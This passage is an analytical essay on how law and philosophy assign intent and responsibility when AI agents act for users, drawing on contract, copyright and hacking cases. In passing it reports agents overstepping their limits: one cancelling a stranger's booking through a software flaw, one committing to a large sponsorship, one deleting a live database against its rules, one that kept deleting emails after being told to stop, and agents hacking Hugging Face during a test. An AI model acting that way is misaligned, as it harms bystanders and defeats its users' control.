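Shortwave's chief executive, Andrew Lee, told the newspaper that users could let an agent draft any number of emails but require it to check with them before sending any. Kyle Wild, an engineer who lets his agent text friends and businesses, was more relaxed, pointing out that human employees make mistakes too. However, employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes.

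### Rules for automated contracts

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, dealt with part of this problem long before language models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 US states have adopted it. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies New York as the exception.

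Under section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), which is in standard form, two programs can make a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. A program can also make a contract with a person. Gervais and Nay explain that the user's decision to put the program to work provides the necessary intent. That intent is very general. Heyneman may have been willing for his agent to make arrangements without having this sponsorship in mind.

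Under section 14, therefore, a user cannot escape a deal merely because nobody looked at it. But the act leaves the substantive rules of contract unchanged, as a commentary published by the Alaska Legislature stresses, so a user can still argue that the agent lacked authority or that the other side knew of a mistake. The drafters' comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters also predicted that programs might one day act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt.

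The act gives more protection to people who make a slip while dealing with someone else's program. If a customer types 100 instead of 10 and the seller's website gives no chance to correct it, the customer can cancel by reporting the error promptly and returning the goods unused. Someone whose own program makes the slip has no similar right to cancel.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law has since adopted a model law under which the parties to a contract can agree on whose action an automated system's output is (UNCITRAL, 2024). If they haven't agreed, the output is the action of the person who uses the system to produce it, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this.

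UNCITRAL's accompanying guide (2025) explains that attribution does not depend on the user's state of mind or on whether they knew about each step. To identify the right person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited. The guide also separates attribution from liability, which other laws govern.

The drafters considered adding a rule on how to determine what a user intended or knew. One suggestion was to infer this from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone started it. They decided against a rule because countries' laws vary so much, and left the matter to judges.

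Article 8 covers unexpected actions. The other side can't rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- the person to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it, and
- the other side knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

Suppose an agent orders 1,000 chairs for an office of ten people. A local supplier who furnished the office last year should realise that something has gone wrong, and can't insist on the sale. An online warehouse that knows nothing about the buyer can probably insist on it. Neither case requires anyone to establish what the buyer privately wanted.

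In the Davos case, Heyneman could argue that no reasonable user expects a request for a speaking slot to end in a $31,000 commitment. The businessman might answer that agents are known to exceed their instructions. But Heyneman would also have to show that the businessman knew or should have known that the offer had surprised Heyneman, which would be hard if the businessman thought he was dealing with Heyneman himself.

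Article 8 is optional for countries that adopt the model law, because some drafters thought existing rules on mistake were enough. The model law covers only contracts, so it wouldn't help the stranger at Bird's gym, who had no contract with him.

### Ten bitcoins for one ether

Sometimes the law needs to know what someone had in mind when a program made the deal. The best-known decision on this is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed most of the offers that kept the market going. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update that program, which then lost access to outside prices, and soon few offers were left. The exchange's software wrongly treated two customers as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether at the best price available to repay what they had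 borrowed.

B2C2, a trading firm, had the best available offer. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to offer ether at ten bitcoins each if there were too few other offers to base a price on. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

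A contract may be void if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades when they happened. At the trial, the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared the programs to a kitchen blender, because they did only what their programmers had told them to. The judge therefore looked at what Boonen had in mind when he wrote the code.

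Four of the five appeal judges agreed with this approach. They called B2C2's program deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. He had added the price to keep the software running when the market was empty, not to exploit a mistake, so the trades stood.

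This is very close to asking why Leo, the invented gym member, typed "whatever it takes". If Boonen had chosen his price to catch people who had made a mistake, his case would have been similar to Leo's.

The judges added two points that are useful when thinking about AI agents. It is enough that a programmer had that type of mistake in mind, even without foreseeing the exact one, because "programmers are not expected to be prophets". What people learn after writing the program also counts, until the contract is made, so someone who discovers a flaw and leaves the program running to profit from it can't rely on having been innocent when they wrote it.

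The rest of the reasoning is harder to apply here. Boonen could explain why he had chosen ten bitcoins, but no engineer at a model developer wrote anything about sponsoring Davos, and the same request might have produced a polite enquiry about prices on another night. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that might have "a mind of its own", and declined to decide whether programs are legal agents. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* calls the question of whose mental state counts the "Knowledge Issue".

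The person who gave the instruction is the most sensible replacement for the programmer. They know what they wanted and what they had already seen the agent do, though they may know little about how it works. A court taking this approach would ask what kinds of departure the user had in mind when typing the prompt, and what the user learned while the agent was running. Bird's knowledge of the broken booking limit would count only if he had it before the cancellation.

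Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought that what B2C2 learned after the trades should also count. When people at B2C2 saw the trades the next morning, they realised at once that there had been a mistake, and emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Any human trader would have seen that the price was absurd. Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since nobody had yet relied on them in a way that made it unfair to undo them. The majority objected that both sides had chosen to trade without a final human check, so the court shouldn't add one. Mance thought B2C2 shouldn't keep the money once it knew of the mistake, but he didn't claim that it had intended to exploit anyone overnight.

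### Approving what the agent did

Users usually learn about a departure by reading a message after the event. If they then approve it, agency law may treat the act as though they had authorised it from the start, which is called ratification. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) lists ratification among the ways AI agents could bind companies to contracts.

A principal can ratify by saying so, or by acting in a way that makes sense only if she consents, such as keeping the benefit. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare laptops, and it buys one with an expensive three-year warranty. If she reads the receipt and uses the laptop for a month, she has ratified the purchase. She can't keep the laptop and refuse to pay for the warranty, because a principal must accept or reject a transaction as a whole.

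She must also know the important facts. If the agent reported only that it had found a good laptop at a good price, keeping the laptop doesn't amount to approving a warranty she has never heard of. This requirement matters a great deal for AI agents, because they often report that a task is complete without saying how they did it. But a user who knows she hasn't seen the terms and tells the agent, "Fine, whatever you agreed to," has chosen to take the risk, so the requirement doesn't protect her.

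Heyneman didn't ratify the sponsorship. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, and when he later paid to attend, he seems to have bought something much smaller than the sponsorship. If he had gone to Davos as a sponsor and put his company's logo on the wall, the organisers would have had a strong claim to the full 24,000 francs.

If Bird kept the early class bookings after learning how the agent had got them, he came close to ratifying them. But he rejected the cancellation by telling the agent to reverse it. The agent couldn't, and keeping a benefit that one can't return isn't approval. Bird could have left the waitlist himself, but that wouldn't have given the stranger's place back.

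When a user ratifies an agent's act, the law treats the approval as if it had come earlier, which can bind the user to the act. Ratification doesn't change what the user intended when they typed the prompt. For this reason, criminal law has no general equivalent. Someone who hears about a burglary the next morning and is pleased doesn't become a burglar, though keeping the stolen goods may be a separate offence.

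Approval given afterwards can still be evidence of what the user intended. A user who is happy to keep a place that someone else lost may have hoped for that all along, or may just be pleased with the luck.

### Adopting an accident

Copyright law also recognises a form of approval given afterwards, and it works in the user's favour. In *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), a rival copied engravings of old paintings that a company had commissioned, then argued that the engravings weren't original because they were themselves copies. A federal appeals court disagreed because the engravers had made choices that differed from the paintings. Judge Jerome Frank added that even accidental differences could count. If a copyist's bad eyesight or a clap of thunder changes the picture, he may adopt the change as his own. Frank also cited Plutarch's story of a painter who couldn't get the foam on a horse's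 mouth right, threw his sponge at the picture in a rage, and produced the effect he wanted.

Typing a prompt and adopting the resulting picture in the same way doesn't make a user its author, according to the US Copyright Office's January 2025 report on AI and copyright. The report concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output. The same prompt can produce many different pictures, and trying again doesn't give the user more control over which one appears. Users can still claim copyright in their own contributions, such as changes they make to the picture afterwards.

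The Office reasoned that Jackson Pollock was an author, even though he couldn't predict where every splash of paint would land, because control matters more than predictability. Pollock chose the colours and layers and moved the paint with his own body, whereas someone who picks one AI picture from several is more like a garden owner choosing among plants that grew by themselves.

This helps a user who disowns what an agent did, because a prompt too general to make someone the author of the details is also weak evidence that they intended them. But the user may still be liable. For example, a user could fail to own the copyright in an AI-made advertisement because they didn't make it, and still have to pay the magazine in which the agent placed it because they ratified the deal.

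### Taking responsibility for what one did not intend

Some philosophers think that a person can make themselves responsible for something they did not intend, and sometimes ought to. David Enoch defended this view in "Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency" (2012), using Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Most of us don't blame the driver, but we would think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on. According to Enoch, the driver isn't responsible for the death but should take responsibility for it, by an act of will similar to making a promise. The same can be true of what a person's children or country do. Enoch thought that such things lie in the "penumbra" of a person's agency, close enough for the person to take responsibility for them.

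An AI agent's actions for its user seem to belong there too. Maximilian Kiener applied the idea to AI in "Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?" (2022). Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier proposed that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Kiener rejected this and argued more modestly that a person can make themselves answerable for a harm after it has happened, so that they owe the victims a response, such as an explanation or an apology.

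The modest version is more convincing. Whether people deserve blame depends on what they did and what they had in mind, and they can't change that by making an announcement. They can take on a duty to explain and apologise, just as they can take on a duty by promising. But a company could appoint someone to be answerable for its agents and carry on as before, and the people who most need to take responsibility may refuse to. Enoch partly answers the problem of refusal, since he thinks refusing can itself be wrong.

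A user who apologises for what an AI agent did is therefore not admitting that they intended it. Bird tried to reverse the cancellation and reported the flaw to the software provider. The published accounts don't mention anyone explaining to the stranger why they had lost their place.

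## Dividing the act and the intent among user, deployer and developer

The user, the developer and the deployer all shape what an AI agent does. The developer trains the model, and the deployer builds it into a product and sets its permissions. One approach is to ignore the developer and deployer and treat the agent as a tool, like a browser or a drill, so that whatever it does counts as the user's act.

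### Who went into the shop?

An American appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, took this view on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release not to let its AI products use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and a similar California law.

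In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on an earlier case Facebook won against Power Ventures, which had accessed Facebook accounts with the users' permission but against Facebook's wishes.

The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. When a shopper asks for a kettle, for example, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. All the traffic to Amazon comes from the shopper's own computer. Perplexity compared this to a browser that fills in your address at checkout. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports Amazon's reply that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving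 like an efficient human shopper. At the hearing, one judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report on Stockopedia.

The judges didn't have to answer that question. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The shopper was therefore the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity.

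The user's direction mattered, but it can't have decided the case alone. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges' observation that the Assistant relies on "direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers". If directing the Assistant were enough to count as accessing Amazon, Perplexity would have accessed it too. The difference was that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

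The judges limited the ruling. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against its customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the outcome might change if an AI company had more control over its agent or if the company's servers contacted the website directly. The ruling, which still stands, concerned only a preliminary order. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit turned down Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban.

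### Access without intent

When an agent departs from its instructions, what the user did differs from what the user meant to do. The two were the same for Perplexity's customers, because they had told the Assistant to go to Amazon.

OpenClaw, the program Andrew Bird used, normally runs on the user's own computer or on a server the user rents. It sends text to the model's developer and gets back the next step, much as Comet does. An American court following the Ninth Circuit would probably find that Bird, not Anthropic, accessed the gym's booking system. The court would still have to decide whether he meant to cancel anyone's reservation. Knowing which computer sent the command doesn't help with that, because a person can do something without intending to, as when they call a friend by accident from a phone in their pocket.

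The judges rejected Amazon's reading of the law partly because they thought it could expose shoppers to criminal charges as conspirators or accomplices. But their own reading could also leave shoppers liable. In comments added to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where Perplexity's users stand legally if Perplexity isn't liable. A company can defeat this kind of hacking claim by showing that the user was the one who acted. Users don't have that defense, so if the agent did something they never wanted, their best defense is that they didn't intend it. The tool view is fair to users only if courts take that defense seriously.

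Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, would ask whose errand the agent was running rather than where its commands came from. An agent on a user's errand would normally share the user's right to enter a website, unless the AI company was using the visit for its own purposes. This is a sensible way to decide whether Perplexity could enter the websites its customers could. But Wu also uses the errand to decide who had the intent that the hacking law requires. Software doesn't have intentions as people do, so the intent must belong to a person, and Wu presumes that person is the user.

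That goes too far when the agent breaks into something. The agent was on Bird's errand at the gym throughout, but a person can send an agent on an errand without intending a break-in. It's also possible that no person had the required intent. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. The federal law applies only to a person who accesses a computer intentionally.

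### No blaming the AI

California has dealt with part of this problem in civil cases. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that someone else was at fault, so a user can blame the developer but not the agent.

Under AB 316, a person who was harmed must still prove intent if the claim requires it, and a user who denies intent isn't using the AI's autonomy as an excuse. The two can sound alike because a user who didn't intend the result will naturally say that the agent came up with it. Courts will have to consider that explanation as evidence of what the user intended, but reject it as a reason why nobody should be liable.

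Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also objects to blaming the AI. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes him as resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson also said that when companies claimed an AI system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

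That isn't always true. Brinsa points out that the agent at PocketOS, the company that lost its database, broke its explicit safety rules. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop. But Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on this claim. A company that lets a tool delete a live database can be responsible for the deletion even if the tool didn't follow its instructions.

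Ferguson was speaking mainly about companies, and his remarks aren't law, but his earlier views suggest how he might treat users. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a company selling a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. By that reasoning, a user's liability should depend at least partly on what the user knew about the agent.

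### Five layers

Under the tool view, the whole act belongs to one person. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) divides the act among everyone who shaped it. Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, who has given expert testimony in lawsuits over AI and social media, describes an AI's output as a combination of human intentions, added in five layers. The last column applies his scheme to the gym.

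| Layer | Who acts | What they choose | At the gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective function | Investors and developer | What training rewards | The goals Anthropic trained its model on |
| Training and alignment | Developer | Data, design and feedback | How the model learned to deal with obstacles |
| Deployment | Provider or deployer | Permissions and safeguards | OpenClaw's design, and the accounts Bird connected |
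| User interaction | User | The prompt | The request for a class, and any request about the waitlist |
| Duty of care afterwards | User or operator | Whether to correct the result | Bird's attempt to undo the cancellation |

Hilbert explains the role of chance by comparing a model to a die. If a manufacturer makes a die with only one side, it knows exactly how the die will land. If it makes an ordinary die, it chooses the odds but not the roll. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes some damage. The manufacturer didn't choose the unlucky streak, but it did choose to make a die that could produce one. (Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01 percent, which is about right for one particular number. The chance that all five rolls match, whatever the number, is 6 × (1/6)⁵, or about 0.08 percent.)

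A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer didn't pick the command that a particular user got, but did choose the process that set the odds. In Hilbert's view, randomness therefore moves the fault from the particular result to the design of the distribution, rather than removing it. How serious the fault is depends on what the developer knew or should have known about the rare bad outcomes. A clear warning might then shift responsibility to the user who keeps using the model.

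This division works better for fault than for intent. Each layer contains a deliberate act, but that doesn't mean anybody intended the result. If a guest chokes on a cake, the baker and the host both acted deliberately, but neither meant the guest to choke. Hilbert accepts that often nobody intended the specific output, and asks instead whether people's deliberate choices made that *category* of output foreseeable. This is essentially the reasoning of negligence law, and it has the same difficulty of deciding how broadly to describe the category.

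Hilbert also quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to pretend you don't intend the means you take to your chosen end. This is a good reply to Leo, the invented gym member who was counting on the agent to remove strangers, but a poor one to someone who asked for a class and left the agent to find the means.

### One innocent sentence

Suppose a user types only "Book me a morning class," and the agent removes a stranger from a waitlist. At the user layer, Hilbert would ask whether the instructions dominated the harmful output and whether the user had bypassed reasonable safeguards. This request did not dominate the output, and the user bypassed no safeguards by typing it. The user would still have to heed any warnings and put things right if the agent went wrong. Bird did try to put things right, so on this approach he bears little responsibility for his original request. He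 bears more at the deployment layer, because he gave the agent access to his account.

Hilbert is harsher in one passage, where he writes that unexpected behaviour by a system pursuing a human-given goal "deepens" the responsibility for specifying that goal. His examples include the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face while trying to score well on a security test with their safeguards switched off. That is fair to OpenAI, which chose both the goal and the lack of safeguards. But if the same rule were applied to ordinary users, it would make them *more* responsible the further an agent strayed from anything they had imagined. Hilbert's main idea, that responsibility should depend on how specific each person's intent was, gives a much better answer, because someone who asks for a class has decided almost nothing about how to get it.

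The comparison with a die also leaves out something the user does, which is to change the odds. It would be more accurate to say that the developer supplies a large set of dice and that each prompt picks one of them. Here are some invented chances that an agent will remove a stranger:

| | "Book me in if a place comes up" | "Get me in, whatever it takes" |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 0.1% | 1% |
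| Pushy model | 2% | 20% |

Switching from the narrow prompt to the broad one adds 0.9 percentage points with the cautious model, and switching from the cautious model to the pushy one adds 1.9 points with the narrow prompt. Doing both adds 19.9 points, which is 17.1 more than the two separate effects combined. Those 17.1 points appear only when a pushy model is given a broad prompt, so they can't be attributed to the user or the developer alone. Hilbert similarly says that the layers aren't independent and that courts should divide responsibility by a rule rather than use a probability as each person's share.

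Figures like these can still show when someone added very little risk. A user who typed the narrow prompt added none beyond that of using the agent at all, and if the risk was 2 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the difference came from the model.

### Nine German songs

A German court has treated the simplicity of a prompt as a reason to hold the AI company responsible for the output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that the users were responsible because they had typed the prompts. The court rejected this argument in November 2025. It found that the prompts were simple, while OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models, and was responsible for their memorising the lyrics. The models therefore had the decisive influence on the output. OpenAI could still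 appeal.

The German judges attributed the act to the company, whereas the American judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* attributed it to the user, though in both cases a user typed a short request and a company's AI carried it out. The judges were answering different questions, because entering a computer and copying a song are different acts under different laws.

The Munich case also separates the act from the intent, this time in the user's favour. Anyone who asks a chatbot for a song's lyrics intends to get them. That is much clearer than any intention Bird had about the stranger, yet the court held OpenAI responsible for the copying. The user's intent therefore doesn't settle who is responsible, since a court can also attribute to the user something the user never wanted.

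The court's reasoning would apply only partly to the gym case. Anthropic trained the model that found the cancel command, as OpenAI trained the models that memorised the songs. But the cancellation also required a flaw in somebody else's booking software, while the lyrics came from OpenAI's own models.

### What the law uses intent for

Gervais and Nay would not be surprised that courts reach different answers, because they think the law uses intent to allocate responsibility, not to describe what went on in somebody's mind. In contract law, intent separates binding promises from casual talk. In criminal law it grades blame, and in tort law it can trigger stricter duties. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent, even though companies have no minds.

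Gervais and Nay therefore set aside the question of whether an AI agent really has intentions. If their factors led a court to treat the agent's conduct as intentional, the court would attribute that conduct to an identifiable human or company, and the agent would never become a legal person. They also ran two experiments. One tested whether agents keep pursuing a goal after repeated failures, and the other tested whether they invent negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. They take the results to show how far an agent's behaviour can depart from the human's original direction.

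That distance is a problem for anyone who wants to attribute the agent's "intent" to the user. An agent that meets an obstacle, looks for a way round it and finds an unprotected command seems to be acting very purposefully. But the more of this it worked out for itself, the less the user had decided. The same log could therefore be evidence both that the agent acted intentionally and that the user didn't intend what it did.

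This hardly matters in contract law, which seldom depends on what the user privately wanted. It matters a great deal in criminal law, because a court that attributed the agent's purpose to the user would punish the user for a state of mind that no human had. Gervais and Nay recognize this danger and recommend a targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences in criminal law, which concern the risks a person took in putting the agent to work.

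### When nobody intended it

Sometimes there may be no intention to find. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the classic version of this worry in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and that this requires being able to predict its behaviour. Nobody can fully predict a machine that keeps learning from experience, so blaming its maker or operator would be unjust, and the machine can't take the blame itself. Matthias thought we would have to give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

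Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets. The commander who sent it didn't choose this target. Punishing the aircraft would be absurd. Sparrow thought that somebody must be responsible for deaths in war, so he concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

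The gym case looks like a small example of this. If Bird is telling the truth, he didn't intend the cancellation, Anthropic presumably didn't either, and whoever wrote the booking software just forgot to include a check.

One reply is that people can control an outcome without predicting each step. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that a commander who can decide whether to send an autonomous weapon has some control over whether it does harm. Sven Nyholm suggested in 2018 that we should see people and robots as working together, and that the people are responsible because they set the goals and can supervise or stop the robot. These replies work quite well for a user who is watching the agent, but less well for one who is asleep, though that user did decide beforehand what the agent could access.

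In 2016, by contrast, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accepted that sometimes nobody is to blame but argued that this can be acceptable. If engineers build a bridge to a proper safety standard and an extraordinary flood destroys it, we don't have to blame anyone. But this argument depends on somebody having set a proper standard, and nobody has settled how often an agent may interfere with a stranger's booking.

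Strict liability could still compensate the victims of such machines, and neither Matthias nor Sparrow showed otherwise. The gap is most serious for blame and punishment, which usually depend on a person's state of mind. John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that people want to punish someone for a serious harm even when nobody deserves it, and warned that this could lead them to pick a scapegoat. With AI agents, the scapegoat could be the user, who is often the easiest person to find.

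## Inferring intent from prompts, logs and repeated runs

Courts have to infer intent from evidence, because a user who says "I never meant that" may be lying and nobody can check directly. When an AI agent has done something harmful, the first evidence is usually the act itself, which can make it seem likely that somebody asked for it.

### How much the act proves

Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, shows when that reasoning works. Let *W* mean that the user wanted the harmful act, *N* that the user did not, and *H* that the agent did it. The probability that the user wanted the act, given that it happened, is

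*P*(*W* | *H*) = *P*(*H* | *W*) × *P*(*W*) / [*P*(*H* | *W*) × *P*(*W*) + *P*(*H* | *N*) × *P*(*N*)]

The part before the division sign covers harmful acts for users who wanted them, and the part in square brackets covers all harmful acts.

In an invented example, one user in 1,000 wants the harmful act, and such a user's prompt produces it 80 percent of the time. Suppose a million users type one prompt each:

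| How often innocent users' prompts produce the act | Acts for users who wanted them | Acts for innocent users | Chance that the user wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 runs | 800 | 100 | 89% |
| Once in 1,000 runs | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| Once in 100 runs | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |

The agent's act and the number of users who wanted it are the same in every row, but the more often agents depart from their instructions unprompted, the less a harmful act shows about the user. In tests designed to provoke departures, agents depart in roughly one run in five. If innocent users' prompts produced the act that often, the chance that the user wanted it would be 0.4 percent.

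The chance that a user is guilty depends partly on how many users wanted the act in the first place. Concluding that a user is 99 percent likely to be guilty because innocent prompts produce the act only once in 100 runs ignores how few users wanted it. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Even the top row is poor grounds for a conviction, because punishing everyone in it would punish 100 innocent people along with 800 guilty ones.

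Nobody knows what share of users want a given harm, and it must vary a lot, since plenty of people would like to jump a queue but hardly anyone wants their own inbox wiped. If one user in ten wanted the act, the 7 percent in the bottom row would become 90 percent. Evidence about the person can therefore matter as much as evidence about the agent. Suppose a user in the bottom row had messaged a friend that he would love to see the woman ahead of him thrown off the list, and that users who want a removal are 30 times as likely to write such a message as users who don't. The chance that he wanted the removal would rise from 7 to 71 percent.

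Once we have the prompt, the agent's action is much weaker evidence of what the user intended, because a model responds to the text it receives, whatever the user was hoping for. In the invented gym example, Maya and Leo both typed "get me in, whatever it takes", but only Leo was counting on the agent to remove strangers. With the same agent and settings, a removal is equally likely for either of them, so it can't show which of them intended it. To infer intent, we would have to ask whether people who want a removal are more likely to type those words.

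The agent's act is thus most useful as evidence when the prompt is unavailable, as it usually is to the victim. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) distinguishes agents deployed by their operators to cause harm from agents that cause it unexpectedly during a legitimate task. But a company whose system an agent has been probing sees only the requests, which may look the same in both cases. Krook notes that if the user is anonymous and the chat logs are missing, it is unclear whether the agent followed the user's intent or departed from it.

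### What the user typed and allowed

We can weigh other evidence the same way, by asking how much more often we would find it if the user wanted the harm than if they didn't.

The wording of a prompt can be decisive evidence of what the user intended. Hardly anyone types "cancel Priya's reservation" without wanting Priya to lose it. But almost everyone who wants a place would type "get me into the class", so that prompt is very little evidence that the user wanted someone else to lose theirs.

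Many agents also have standing instructions, which they read at the start of every session. If a user wrote "never change anything that affects other people" a month before the harm, that is good evidence of innocence, because the user had nothing to excuse at the time. An instruction such as "don't keep asking me for permission" is harder to interpret. It makes an accident more likely, but most people who write it are just tired of being interrupted.

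The permissions a user grants are usually better evidence of carelessness than of intent. An agent can't do much without access to accounts, so users who mean no harm give it their passwords too. Access with no innocent use is stronger evidence of intent, for example when a user gives an agent another gym member's login.

Some programs let users switch off approval requests. Yao would treat an informed decision to do this as part of the evidence, and it could increase the user's share of the fault. However, a user who lets an agent send replies by itself hasn't authorized it to invent accusations about people. The setting shows that the user accepted less control, which may help prove recklessness but is far from proving purpose.

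How strongly a dismissed warning suggests intent depends on the user's habits. Someone who has clicked "approve" 200 times in a row probably wasn't reading the requests. If a user refused nine requests and then approved a tenth that described the harm, they probably read it, and the approval is strong evidence that they accepted the harm.

A user's attempt to stop the agent, like Summer Yue's, is good evidence that they didn't intend the result if they acted quickly and had to sacrifice something to do it. An order to stop that comes only after the victim complains is much weaker evidence, and the absence of an order is no evidence either way if the user was asleep.

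### The log as the main record

Yao thinks courts allocating responsibility should focus less on what the user intended. Short instructions in ordinary language make intent hard to prove, and researchers can't reliably identify a purpose from a neural network's internals. Yao would instead make the main evidence the interaction log, a timestamped record of prompts, replies, tool calls and approvals. A court could use it to find where the agent departed from the user's task.

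This is sensible for compensation, which is Yao's subject. A criminal court can't ignore intent if the crime requires it, but the log is still one of the best places to look for evidence of it.

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what OpenClaw, the program Andrew Bird used, leaves on a computer's disk. They installed it on a virtual machine, gave it tasks, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each step. The most useful file was the session transcript, which contains the user's messages, the agent's replies, and every command with its result. Deleting a session only renames the transcript. OpenClaw also keeps old copies of its settings, so an investigator can work out roughly when a user widened the agent's permissions. It keeps separate runtime logs too, but deletes any that are more than 24 hours old. If a command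 appears in those logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have tampered with the transcript.

If Bird still has his transcript, and his version of OpenClaw kept the same records, it should show whether the agent cancelled the stranger's reservation before or after Bird mentioned the waitlist. That order would help to classify the cancellation under Gruber and Hilgert's scheme, which labels each of the agent's actions as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or impossible to classify.

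But a transcript can mislead readers about what the user ordered or knew. When an OpenClaw agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the second agent's transcript can label the first agent's orders as messages from the user. Someone who read only that transcript might blame the user for an order the user never gave. The transcript also contains steps the user may not have seen, since with some models OpenClaw passes on only the final answer. A step's presence in the log therefore doesn't prove that the user knew about it, which is crucial if the charge requires knowledge.

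It is also hard to establish why the agent acted. Gruber and Hilgert point out that the companies behind some leading models release only summaries of the models' reasoning, and even the full reasoning isn't always a reliable guide. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that people may blame a user's instruction when the decisive input was untrusted data from a tool, such as a web page. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) offers a way to trace an action back through the agent's history, but cautions that the resulting chain is only evidence from the record and doesn't establish what caused the model's choice or who is responsible.

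Users may also delete logs or release only the parts that help them. Krook cites the *New York Times* lawsuit against Microsoft as precedent for ordering the preservation of chat logs. Yao would let courts draw an unfavourable conclusion against whoever controlled the logging if logs are missing or self-serving. Yao has developers and deployers in mind, but OpenClaw's files are on a machine the user controls. It would be fair to draw that conclusion against a user who erased a transcript the day after a complaint, but not against one whose program deleted its own runtime logs on schedule.

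### Running the prompt again

A log covers only one run. An investigator can also give the same prompt to the same agent many times and count how often the harm happens again.

Rerunning the agent with the prompt a user claims to have typed is a useful check on the user's story. Suppose a user claims to have typed only "book me a morning class". If the agent removes a stranger from the class in 30 out of 100 reruns, the claim is easy to believe. If it removes nobody in 300 reruns, we might suspect that the user typed something else, but we need to know how strong that evidence is.

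If the true rate of removals is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

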